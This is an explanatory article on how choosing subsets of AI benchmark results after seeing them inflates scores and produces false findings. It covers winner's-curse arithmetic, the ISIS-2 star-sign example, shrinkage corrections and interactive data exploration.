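# Choosing subsets of AI evaluation results after seeing them: when slicing misleads and when it does not

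## What is a slice of an evaluation, and what does selection bias mean here?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. The most common kind is a benchmark, a set of questions or tasks with a way of marking the answers. The result is usually a single number, such as the percentage the model got right. Developers and outside auditors often break that number down by topic, difficulty, language or something the model wrote. Choosing which part to report after seeing the results is post-hoc slicing. Medical statisticians have warned against a very similar habit since at least the 1980s.

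Suppose a model answers 700 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly, a score of 70%. An analyst tries some filters on the results and notices that the model got 26 of the 30 questions about contract law right, which is 87%. The analyst writes that the model is strong on contract law. The arithmetic is correct and no answers were hidden, but whether the 87% supports that claim depends partly on how many filters the analyst tried first.

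An item is one question or task in a benchmark. A run is one attempt by a model at an item, or at a longer scenario in which the model acts step by step, and a transcript is the record of that attempt. A slice is a subset of items or runs that share some property, such as a topic, a length or the presence of a phrase. A slice is pre-specified if the analyst chose it before seeing any results, and post-hoc if the analyst chose it after seeing at least some of them. The score is the average mark, which is the share of right answers when each answer is marked right or wrong.

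The standard error of a score is roughly how far the score would typically fall from the true rate if someone tested again on a fresh set of similar items. For right-or-wrong answers, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, where $s$ is the score and $n$ is the number of items. The standard error is 1.4 percentage points for the whole benchmark and 6.2 for the contract-law slice. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives the usual 95% confidence interval, which is about 67% to 73% for the benchmark and about 75% to 99% for the slice. The slice's interval excludes the benchmark's score of 70%, so contract law looks like a real strength. But the formula assumes that the analyst did not pick the slice because of its score.

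It also assumes that the items are independent, which is likely to be false in a slice. Models tend to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that accounting for this roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark (1.34 against 0.44), and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which sets the same school maths problems in many languages. If the 30 contract-law questions concern only five contracts, they may provide much less evidence than 30 independent questions would.

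A null hypothesis is the assumption that there is nothing to find. Here, it is that the model's true rate on contract law is 70%, the same as everywhere else. Even if that is true, a slice of 30 items fixed in advance would show 26 or more right answers about three times in a hundred, so an analyst who tries dozens of filters has a good chance of finding a slice that does.

### A fixed list and the wider population

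If a model got 26 of 30 contract-law items right, that is a fact about those 30 items, and it stays true even if the analyst tried ten thousand filters to find them. The claim that the model gets about 87% of contract-law questions right is an estimate about questions that nobody has asked yet. Its error depends on how many items there were and how the analyst chose them.

For the second kind of claim, Miller treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls performance on the benchmark's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the broader universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". These terms appear in NIST's *New Report*, a summary of *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026).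 Generalized accuracy has wider error bars because they include the uncertainty from which questions happen to be in the benchmark. According to NIST, two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

There is a complication. Benchmark accuracy has error bars too, because a model asked the same question twice may answer differently. The 26 right answers are a matter of record, but the model's usual performance on those 30 items could be a bit higher or lower. Miller separates the two sources of noise:

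$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the score, used as an estimate of the wider rate, and $x$ is the model's long-run average on an item, so $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ measures how much items differ in difficulty for that model. $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ is the average noise between repeated answers to the same item. Running every item $K$ times divides this noise term by $K$ but does not change $\operatorname{Var}(x)$. In Miller's worked example, $x$ is spread evenly from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), which makes $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ 1/12 and the noise term 1/6, so even unlimited repetition would remove only two thirds of the variance.

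For the contract-law slice, re-running the 30 items a hundred times would measure very precisely how the model does on those items and reveal any luck in its original answers. But it would not show whether the 30 questions happened to suit the model. To test that, the analyst needs new contract-law questions.

Sometimes only the fixed list matters, as when a developer checks that a model now passes a particular set of tests it used to fail. But most people who read a benchmark score care about how the model will do on questions outside the list. A law firm choosing a model, for example, cares about the questions its own clients will bring.

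### Three errors with one name

"Selection bias" is error caused by choosing the data, or which estimate to report, in a way related to the result. People use the term for at least three different mistakes, and slicing can produce all of them.

In its oldest and broadest use, "selection bias" means that the sample does not represent the group under study. *Selection Bias Tracking and Detailed Subset Comparison for High-Dimensional Data* (Borland, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool for exploring patient records and gives an example of how filtering causes this bias. Doctors cannot prescribe certain drugs together, so an analyst who filters for patients on one of them ends up with hardly any patients on the other, and may never notice because the second drug is not on the screen. The contract-law filter could cause the same problem. Suppose the contract-law items are mostly short multiple-choice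 questions and the rest of the benchmark asks for long written answers. The 87% might then reflect skill at multiple choice rather than at contract law.

Epidemiologists who study cause and effect use "selection bias" more narrowly. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, the bias arises when both the exposure and the outcome, or things correlated with them, affect who ends up in the sample. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* gives the example of estimating the effect of obesity on mortality only among people with heart disease, which obesity may cause. The non-obese patients in that group must have developed heart disease for some other reason, and if that reason is more dangerous than obesity, obesity will look safer than it is.

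In an AI evaluation, the risk of selection bias is greatest when analysts filter runs by what happened during them. An item's topic and language are fixed before the model sees it, but the transcript's length, or whether it contains the phrase "let me double-check", is determined during the run and may depend on how hard the item is for the model. An analyst who keeps only the runs with double-checking may therefore get a different mix of easy and hard items, so the score on those runs is weak evidence of whether double-checking helps.

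The remaining error comes from making several estimates and reporting the best one. It can occur even when the sample is representative and the filter is sensible. Each estimate is the true value plus some error, so the highest estimate tends to be one whose error is positive. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, shows that even the larger of two estimated averages overstates the true value. The uncorrected estimate does best when the groups' true averages are far apart, and corrections are useful when they are close. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) gives a correction for medical subgroups that subtracts an estimate of the winner's curse and adjusts the confidence interval to account for the search.

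It matters which of these errors someone has in mind, because they need different cures. Fixing the contract-law slice in advance would stop the analyst from picking it for its high score. It would do nothing about the multiple-choice problem, and a plan to keep only the runs with double-checking would mislead just as badly if the analyst had written it down a year earlier. (Trialists have yet another use for the phrase. In *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, it refers to steering particular kinds of patient towards one treatment. That has no real counterpart when every model answers every item.)

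### Aspirin and the signs of the zodiac

The standard example of how subgroups can mislead comes from a trial of heart-attack treatments, reported in *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988). The trial randomly assigned 17,187 patients at 417 hospitals to take either aspirin or a placebo for a month. Over five weeks, 804 of the 8,587 patients on aspirin died of vascular causes (9.4%), against 1,016 of the 8,600 on placebo (11.8%). Aspirin cut the odds of vascular death by 23%, with a standard error of 4 points, so there was no serious doubt that it worked.

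The researchers then divided the patients by star sign. Aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% (standard error 13) for patients born under Gemini or Libra, and to lower them by 28% (standard error 5) for everyone else. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, gives the numbers of deaths behind these percentages and explains how the two signs were chosen.

| Star sign | Deaths on aspirin | Deaths on placebo |
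|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

The researchers worked out the effect of aspirin for each of the 12 astrological signs, then combined the signs for which it seemed least promising. Aspirin seemed most promising for Capricorns, whose mortality it appeared to halve.

The 9% increase on its own could easily be due to chance. But the gap between the two groups is 37 points, with a standard error of about 14, so a reader who ran an ordinary test without knowing about the search would conclude that aspirin works differently for Geminis and Libras. That test is valid for two groups fixed in advance, but these groups were chosen only because of their results.

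The astrological effect is a useful check on the method because nobody believes in it. The ISIS-2 group noted that two medically sensible subgroups differed from the rest about as much as the star signs did. Aspirin seemed not to prevent deaths among diabetics or among people who had already had a heart attack, and a doctor could easily have invented a reason for either result. Yet among patients with an earlier heart attack, aspirin clearly reduced further heart attacks (38 among 1,454 patients, against 66 among 1,483 without it), so it was hard to believe that it had no effect on deaths. The group concluded that the overall result is the best estimate for any star sign. It should also carry more weight than a medical subgroup's own numbers when there is little evidence that the subgroups really differ.

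Doctors and regulators have acted on weaker findings than these. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, a 1978 trial of aspirin after transient ischaemic attacks (brief, stroke-like episodes) suggested that women did not benefit, though only 179 of the 585 patients were women. The US Food and Drug Administration approved aspirin for this use in men only, and did not include women until 1998.

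This is why medical researchers distinguish pre-specified subgroups from post-hoc ones. *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* describes pre-specified subgroups as planned and documented before anyone examines the data, ideally with a prediction of the effect's direction. It considers no significance test reliable for post-hoc subgroups. The problem is multiplicity, the number of comparisons that researchers made or could have made before reporting one. Readers can find that number in a written plan. Without a plan, even the researchers may not know it, because they might have tried a different subgroup if this one had looked uninteresting.

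ISIS-2 also has a good example of a planned subgroup. Its other drug, streptokinase, dissolves clots, and there was reason to expect it to work better the sooner patients received it. The protocol therefore specified a separate analysis by hours since the onset of pain. Streptokinase reduced the odds of death by 35% in patients treated within four hours, 16% in those treated at 5 to 12 hours, and 21% at 13 to 24 hours. The benefit did not decline smoothly, but it was still greater with early treatment when the ISIS-2 group pooled six trials. Peto would take one pre-specified subgroup somewhat more seriously than the rest, but warns that a protocol listing several can still produce badly wrong answers.

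### Why evaluators slice anyway

Reporting only the average can also mislead, because it can hide a group of items on which the model fails. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 items in the invented benchmark are in Swahili, and the model gets 10 of them right. It gets 690 of the other 960 right, so the total is still 70%. A reader who sees only that figure can't tell that the model gets three quarters of the Swahili items wrong.

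Real benchmarks also have harder and easier parts. NIST analysed the results of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found that the chemistry questions were harder for the models than the physics and biology questions. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) includes detailed results as well as summary ones because a single score can obscure differences between content areas.

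*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) planted hidden weak spots on purpose to see whether a search could find them. It added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to X-ray images, and made each mark more common in images that showed disease. A model trained on such images can learn to treat the tag as a sign of disease. It may then do well on average but miss disease in patients whose images have no tag. Nobody would think to pre-specify "patients without the tag" as a subgroup, so someone has to look for it after the model has made its mistakes.

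The trialists' advice to rely on the overall result made sense for their problem. The ISIS-2 group estimated that giving streptokinase to patients it could not help might cause one or two unnecessary deaths per thousand, while withholding both drugs from patients they could help might cause about fifty. Someone checking whether a model is safe often has the opposite worry, that people will overlook a real failure because the average is good.

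Evaluators also have options that trialists lack. They can often publish every slice, or write new items and rerun the model within days, whereas ISIS-2 took nearly three years to enrol its patients. Sometimes they only need to show that a failure exists, and then it may not matter how hard they looked. But the analyst with the contract-law result did much the same thing as the researchers who picked out Gemini and Libra, and had far more filters to choose from than 12 star signs. Which parts of the medical lesson about post-hoc subgroups, if any, apply to AI evaluations?

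## How much can a score rise when the slice is chosen after the results?

Suppose a model's true success rate is 70% on every topic in a 500-item benchmark, and an analyst sorts the items by topic into 20 slices of 25. Any difference between the slices' scores is then due to chance.

By the formula given earlier, each slice's score has a standard error $\sigma$ of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/25} \approx 0.092$, or 9.2 percentage points. A typical slice therefore scores somewhere between 61% and 79%. But the analyst reports the best of the 20. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the expected score of the best of $K$ separate slices is

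$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}] \approx p + e_K\,\sigma$$

where $p$ is the true rate and $e_K$ is the average size of the largest of $K$ random draws from a bell curve, measured in standard errors. There is no exact formula for $e_K$, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* has a table of it for up to 200 draws. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The best of 20 slices therefore shows about 70 + 1.87 × 9.2, or 87%. By symmetry the worst shows about 53%. The analyst sees a gap of 34 points between the model's best and worst topics, although nothing differs.

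The bell curve is an approximation, because a slice of 25 items can only score in steps of four points. The exact calculation gives an average of 86% for the best slice and 52% for the worst. About half the time, at least one slice has at least 22 of 25 answers right (88%).

Suppose the analyst now writes 25 new questions on the winning topic and runs the model on them. The expected score is 70%, because the luck that raised the first score does not carry over. The chance of 22 or more correct answers is only about 3%, the same as for any slice fixed in advance. The analyst has to report the new score on its own, because pooling the old and new answers would give about 79% and keep half of the original luck. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found that the winner's curse can also inflate scores when developers tune a model's prompt on benchmark items.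 Real slices can drop just as sharply. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, saw one gap in error rates shrink from 36 points to 5 on held-out items.

Ordinary error bars understate how far the best slice's score can be from its true rate. The usual 95% interval for a slice with 22 right out of 25 runs from 75% to 101%, which excludes the true rate and extends past 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that this formula makes error bars too narrow when there are few items. In their simulations, its 95% intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time even with 100 items. The formula also gives a standard error of zero when every answer in a slice is right. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 70% to 96%. The Wilson interval corrects for the small number of items but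 not for choosing the best slice. An interval that misses the truth exactly 5% of the time for a single slice will miss it about 40% of the time for the best of 20.

### Two equally good models

Comparisons between models have the same problem. Suppose models A and B are equally good on every topic, and the analyst tests on each slice whether A beats B. The test is one-sided at the 5% level, so it gives A a false "win" one time in 20. The chance of at least one false win across 20 independent slices is

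$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

or 64%. If the analyst would be equally happy to report a win for B, each slice has a 10% chance of producing something to report, and the total rises to 88%.

Comparing more models makes the problem worse. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that $M$ models make $M(M-1)/2$ pairs. Ten models make 45 pairs, so 20 slices allow 900 comparisons. If all ten models were equally good, about 45 of those comparisons, or 5%, would still come out as wins.

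How big a false win looks depends on the standard error of the difference between the two scores. Miller gives it as

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' marks on the same items. If A and B answer different items, $r$ is zero and the standard error is 13.0 points for a slice of 25. If they answer the same items, an easy set of questions helps both of them, and much of that luck cancels out when the analyst subtracts one score from the other. With $r = 0.5$ the standard error falls to 9.2 points.

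A correlation of about 0.5 is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the difference between two models' scores has about the same standard error as one model's score, as $r = 0.5$ implies. In Wang's example, two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 coding problems must differ by 11 points for a significant result if the analyst ignores the pairing, and by 8 points if the analyst uses it. If the analyst also averages many answers to each problem, the required difference falls to between 2 and 4 points.

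For the 20 slices, using the same items reduces A's largest lead over B from about 24 points to about 17 on average. It does not make a false win any less likely, because the lead that A needs to pass the test falls too, from 21 points to 15. The chance of at least one false win is 64% either way. (An analyst who gives both models the same items but uses the formula for different items will get fewer false wins, about an 18% chance of at least one. The price is missing more of the real differences.)

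### Slice size, number of slices and overlap

The table uses the formula for the best of $K$ slices to show how far the best slice is expected to score above a true rate of 70%, in percentage points.

| Items per slice | Best of 5 slices | Best of 20 slices | Best of 100 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.7 | 17.1 | 23.0 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| 400 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 5.7 |

The bell-curve approximation overstates the figure for 100 slices of 25 items by about two points. Quadrupling the number of items in each slice halves the distortion, while going from 20 slices to 100 increases it by only about a third, so choosing among a few small slices can inflate a score more than choosing among 100 large ones.

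On a fixed benchmark, though, more slices usually means smaller ones. If the analyst cuts the 500 items into 5 topics of 100, the model's score on its best topic will average about 75%. With 50 topics of 10, that average rises to about 98%, and there is a 76% chance that the model gets a perfect score on at least one topic.

When slices differ in size, the small ones tend to have both the highest and the lowest scores. *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026) reports that its search tended to pick small subgroups in simulated medical data with no real effect. The search could set the subgroup's boundary anywhere from 30 to 60, with 30 giving the smallest subgroup, and the median boundary it chose was 40.

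Fairness audits, which compare a model's performance across groups of people, have the same problem. According to *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022), the usual summary measures exaggerate the gaps between groups and can suggest a gap where there is none. They exaggerate most when some groups are very small, and combining race with ten-year age bands can leave many groups with one person each. Dropping the small groups would reduce the noise but could also remove already marginalised people from the audit.

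Combining properties quickly produces many small slices. Suppose the analyst has tagged every item with five yes/no properties, such as whether the question is long or contains a number. A filter can require "yes", require "no" or ignore the property, which makes three options for each. That gives $3^5 = 243$ filters, or 242 after removing the one that ignores every property and returns the whole benchmark. Ten properties give $3^{10} - 1 = 59{,}048$. On a benchmark of 500 items, many of those filters match few or no items, but setting a minimum slice size can still leave thousands. If each property splits the items evenly and independently of the others, 4,520 of the filters select about 31 items or more. These counts assume that the analyst fixed the properties beforehand, rather than choosing each filter after seeing the result of the last one.

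But because the 242 slices overlap, they offer fewer than 242 independent chances of a high score by luck. The five yes/no properties divide the benchmark into 32 cells that don't overlap, and each slice is one cell or several combined. Each item belongs to 31 slices, so one lucky answer raises 31 scores. For two slices with $a$ and $b$ items, $c$ of them shared, the correlation between the errors in their scores is about $c/\sqrt{ab}$. If one slice makes up half of the other, this correlation is about 0.71.

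If each test of models A and B still has a 5% chance of a false win, at least one false win would be practically certain across 242 independent slices. The 32 cells alone give an 81% chance, so the true figure for the overlapping slices lies between the two. Overlap leaves the average number of false wins at about 12 but makes them occur in clusters. An analyst might see A win on eight related slices and think the wins confirm each other, when they mostly come from the same few items where A got lucky.

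*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how much this kind of correlation matters when a developer tests several variants of a model and submits the best one. In its scenarios, picking the best of 27 related variants called for the same correction as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the variants' scores were. Identical variants would need no correction. The same reasoning applies to slices, so judging the problem by the raw number of filters exaggerates it, sometimes by a lot.

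On a real leaderboard, which ranks models by score, the inflation can be much smaller than the simple formula predicts. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software engineering tasks, and a recent snapshot ranked 173 models on it, with two tied at the top on 79.2%. If all 173 were equally good and their errors were independent, the leader's score would be about 4.9 points too high on average. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the actual inflation at 0.9 points by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from the benchmark and ranking the models again. The inflation is smaller partly because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, and partly because most of the 173 models are worse than the leaders and so had little chance of winning by luck.

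Even 0.9 points matters on a leaderboard, since 7 of the 13 increases in the top score on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, Xu and colleagues' estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. They checked the method by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The top model's score was off by 2.38 points on average without the correction and 0.73 with it.

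### When the slices really differ

The example so far assumes that the model is equally good at every topic, which is unrealistic. If some topics really are easier for the model, the highest-scoring slice is more likely to be one of them, and less of its high score will be due to luck.

Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for a choice between three options with equally noisy estimates. If the options are equally good, the estimate for the apparent best is 0.85 standard errors too high on average. This falls to 0.54 if their true values are spaced one standard error apart, and to 0.07 if they are spaced three apart. (The original paper mistakenly gave 0.22 for a spacing of one standard error.) For slices of 25 items, a standard error is 9.2 points, so if three topics have true rates of 61%, 70% and 79%, the highest score would be about 5 points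 too high on average.

Ordinary confidence intervals also become more reliable as the real differences grow. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated picking the highest of many noisy estimates and putting an ordinary 90% interval around it. The interval contained the winner's true value less than 1% of the time when there were no real differences, 78% of the time when there were moderate ones, and 89% when they were large. But these rates are averages, and coverage can be much lower when the wrong candidate wins. In another simulation, one candidate was truly ahead by four standard errors, and the ordinary interval never contained the winner's true value when a different candidate came out on top.

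So how much of an observed 87% should the analyst believe? The standard answer is to shrink the score towards the average. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* recommends starting from a prior, which is an assumption about how the true values are spread out before anyone sees the results. Suppose the true slice scores follow a bell curve around an average $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$. The best estimate of a slice's true score, given an observed score $y$, is then

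$$\hat\theta = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(y - \mu)$$

The fraction is the share of the observed variation between slices that comes from differences in their true scores. If true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the standard error is 9.2, the fraction is 25/(25 + 84), or 0.23. An observed score of 87% is 17 points above the average, and the analyst should keep about 4 of those points, which gives an estimated true score of about 74%. The estimate rises to 79% if the standard deviation of true scores is 10 points and falls to 71% if it is 2 points.

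The number of slices does not appear in this formula, so if the prior is right, an observed 87% gives an estimate of 74% whether the analyst looked at one slice or all 20. The search still matters because the estimate depends heavily on $\tau$, and the right $\tau$ depends on which slices were searched. Someone who tries thousands of arbitrary filters is mostly looking at slices with little real difference between them, so $\tau$ should be small and the estimate should stay close to 70%.

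$\tau$ is hard to measure. The analyst can compare how much the slice scores vary with how much they would vary by chance alone. In the example, the scores should have a standard deviation of 9.2 points if the true scores are all equal ($\tau = 0$) and 10.4 points if $\tau$ is 5 points. But with 20 slices, the measured standard deviation could easily be off by 1.5 points, so the analyst can barely tell the two cases apart and has to rely partly on judgement or on results from other benchmarks.

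Shrinkage still seems better than using raw slice scores. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions in simulated medical trials, and all of them had a lower average squared error than the raw subgroup estimates. Some of the models also handle overlapping subgroups, but they have slightly more bias and less reliable intervals than models that take one patient characteristic at a time.

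The simple formula can also shrink too much. In the earlier example, the model got only 10 of the benchmark's 40 Swahili items right, while its overall score was 70%. With $\tau$ at 5 points, the formula would raise the Swahili score from 25% to about 55%, which is far too high. The original score is more than six standard errors below the average, and even a search through 59,048 slices of that size would have less than one chance in a thousand of finding one so low by luck. The formula overcorrects because its prior treats such a large real difference as almost impossible. Wolbers and colleagues also tested a prior that shrinks most subgroups strongly but lets a few avoid this if the data support it. They suggest that researchers might not shrink a subgroup at all if there was good reason to expect a difference, as there might be for a language that was rare in the model's training data.

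An observed 87% on 25 items is much less extreme, at 1.9 standard errors above the average. If true rates vary across topics with a standard deviation of 5 points around 70%, this result raises the chance that the topic's true rate is above 70% from 50% to about 81%. The true rate probably lies between 65% and 83%. The contract-law slice, with 26 right answers out of 30, gives almost the same estimate. This is weak evidence that the model is good at contract law, but it makes contract law a better topic to test with new questions than one picked at random.

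## What changes when each slice is chosen in the light of the last?

Someone exploring results on a dashboard usually looks at a chart, clicks on the part that stands out, and splits that part again, rather than picking the best of 20 slices listed in advance. This is adaptive analysis, in which the analyst chooses each step based on earlier results from the same data. A slice found this way can owe more to luck than one picked from a fixed list, and the comparisons behind it are much harder to count.

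### Four cuts from 70% to 87%

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 items correctly. An analyst has tagged each item with ten yes/no properties, such as whether the question is long or mentions a date. Each property splits the items in half, and the properties are independent of one another and of whether the model answers correctly.

The analyst splits the benchmark by each property in turn, which gives 20 halves, and keeps the half with the highest score. The two halves of a split must average 70%, so if one scores 71.4%, the other scores 68.6%. By chance alone, a half typically differs from the whole by $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the score and $n$ is the number of items before the cut. That is 1.45 points for 1,000 items. As before, the best of 20 is about 1.87 standard errors above average, so the first cut adds about 2.7 points (1.87 × 1.45).

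The analyst then splits the surviving 500 items by each of the nine remaining properties, keeps the best half again, and carries on. With $m$ properties left to choose from, each cut adds about

$$\text{gain} \approx e_{2m}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $e_{2m}$ is the multiplier for the best of $2m$ halves, such as 1.87 for 20.

| Cut | Properties left | Items before and after | Score before | Average gain | Score after |
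|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 → 500 | 70.0% | 2.7 | 72.7% |
| 2 | 9 | 500 → 250 | 72.7% | 3.6 | 76.3% |
| 3 | 8 | 250 → 125 | 76.3% | 4.8 | 81.1% |
| 4 | 7 | 125 → 62 | 81.1% | 6.0 | 87.1% |

Each cut gains more than the one before because fewer items means more noise. Having one property fewer to choose from makes little difference.

The analyst ends up with about 62 items, of which the model got 54 right. The usual 95% interval runs from about 79% to 95%. If the analyst had fixed those 62 items in advance, the model would have got 54 or more right only about once in 700 times. The slice's description, perhaps "long questions with a date, no calculation and a named person", also sounds like something the model might be good at, but on new questions of that description the model would score 70%. An analyst who wanted a low score could keep the lower-scoring half each time and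 end up at about 51%.

These figures are approximate because they assume a bell curve, exactly equal halves, and chance differences at each cut that are independent of earlier cuts. The cuts are not quite independent. A property that wasn't chosen at the first cut can't have had an extreme split across the whole benchmark, so it is slightly less likely to have one in the half that was kept. The true average is therefore probably about a point lower. Real properties also overlap (long questions contain more dates), which leaves effectively fewer to choose from, and some of them do affect the score.

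The analyst in this example saw 20 + 18 + 16 + 14 = 68 scores. Picking the best of 68 separate slices of 62 items would give a score of only about 84%, and it would take nearly 400 such slices to reach 87%. Chance inflates the best score more per slice examined in a step-by-step search, because each new slice is drawn from items that have already done well.

### The comparisons that nobody made

An analyst who makes only one comparison can still be misled. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this problem the garden of forking paths. *The garden of forking paths in visualization* (Pu and Kay, 2018) applies the idea to software for exploring data through charts.

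Suppose an analyst wants to know whether model A reasons better than model B, and has to decide which items count as reasoning. They see in the results that A leads on questions that take several steps, so they test that group. They run only this test, and their definition of reasoning is sensible. But if the answers had come out differently, A might have led on questions that need a calculation, and the analyst would then have tested those with an equally good justification.

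A 5% error rate is how often the whole procedure, including the choice of definition, would produce a false win if repeated on many sets of answers from equally good models. If there are five reasonable definitions covering separate items, and the analyst would always end up choosing one that shows a significant lead for A, the chance of a false win is $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%, even though the analyst would record only one test each time. This can happen even if the analyst is honest and unaware of having made a choice.

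This makes multiplicity hard to count, because the paths that the analyst didn't take leave no record. Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, quote questions that the statistician John Tukey thought an analyst should ask at this stage, including "How many had a real chance to be looked at?" For the four cuts above, the answer could be one (the slice the analyst reported), 68 (the scores they saw) or 3,360 (the slices defined by four properties where the clicks could have ended). The software can log the 68 scores, but it can't log which of the 3,360 slices the analyst would have found worth reporting, or whether they would have stopped after two cuts if the score had already looked good.

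### How often do people get fooled?

*Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measured how often people exploring data see patterns that aren't there. The researchers gave 28 university students a charting tool and up to 15 minutes to explore a dataset about either online shoppers or sleep. The students had to write down any observations they thought were reliable. They were working with data the researchers had generated, with some real relationships and a lot of noise, so the researchers knew which observations were true.

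The students reported 155 insights, and over 60% were false. *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (Zgraggen, 2018), the doctoral thesis that includes the study, reports that when a student reported a pattern, rather than the absence of one, it was false 74% of the time on average. The thesis also reports that students who rated their own statistical background more highly were no more accurate, though a study of 28 people could easily miss a modest link.

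The 74% error rate partly reflects how the researchers built the data. A dataset with 10 attributes had 5 related pairs out of 45, and one with 12 attributes had 6 out of 66. Anyone who picked pairs at random and called them related would have been wrong about 90% of the time. The students did better than that, and people exploring data with more real patterns would have a lower error rate.

The researchers turned each insight into a statistical test and ran it on the same data the student had explored, correcting for the number of insights reported. Of the patterns that passed, 11% were still false, about twice the 5% that the correction is supposed to allow. When they ran the tests on newly generated data, the figure fell to about 5%.

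They could also reduce it to roughly 5% without new data, but only by correcting for the comparisons that students had made and not reported. To find these, they showed each student a recording of their session, overlaid with eye-tracking data, and asked what they had been comparing. They counted 620, or four for every insight reported. This would be hard to do outside a laboratory.

Most of the improvement in this experiment came from running any proper test, which cut the false share from 74% to 11%. Accounting for the search removed about half of what was left. The students' biggest mistake was underestimating ordinary noise. Error bars on an evaluation dashboard would fix much of that, but not the errors that come from searching.

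Nobody in the earlier study had a financial reason to be careful, but Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and Insights*, rewarded participants for taking multiple comparisons into account. Participants still controlled false discoveries less well than a formal correction would have, although some ways of displaying uncertainty helped.

### Is looking at a chart a statistical test?

Hullman and Gelman agree that people read too much into charts, and they cite the students' results as evidence. But they object to treating exploration as a series of tests that someone could list and correct for. Someone looking at a single scatterplot can judge simultaneously whether the points are clumped, curved or lopsided, and may not know what they were checking until something looks odd. On this view, the count of 620 depends heavily on how the researchers chose to convert looking at charts into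 tests.

Hullman and Gelman propose that looking at a chart is a "model check". The viewer has an idea, perhaps vague, of what the data should look like, and notices where the real data departs from it. A statistical test checks whether a difference is exactly zero, which is often implausible to begin with, but someone exploring data usually wants to know where the expectation fails and by how much. They therefore want software to make the expectation visible, for example by drawing simulated data next to the real data.

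This would work well for a simple bar chart of evaluation results. For the 20 equally easy topics in the earlier example, the software could show the real chart beside several simulated ones in which the model is equally good at every topic. The tallest bars in the simulated charts would average 86%, so a real bar at 88% would look unremarkable, and the analyst wouldn't need to count anything.

It is harder after four cuts. If the software compares the final slice with simulated slices of 62 random items, 87% will look extraordinary, because only one in 700 would do as well. The fair comparison is with simulated benchmarks that have gone through the same search, and those would also end up at about 87%. So Hullman and Gelman's argument is a good reason to explore freely and not to take any particular count of comparisons too seriously. It doesn't remove the need to account for the search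 when someone reports the result as a finding. (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, took the approach that Hullman and Gelman criticise, and built a correction for multiple tests into the charting software.)

### When the slice is no longer what its label says

Filtering can also mislead when chance plays no part, because a filter on one property shifts others too, as when the contract-law items were mostly multiple choice. Borland and colleagues give an example with 1,732 hospital patients diagnosed with pain. Filtering for obesity leaves 227 patients and raises the share with sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops and starts during sleep, from 29% to 59%. An analyst who compares how well a drug works in the obese patients and in all 1,732 is also comparing groups with very different rates of sleep apnoea.

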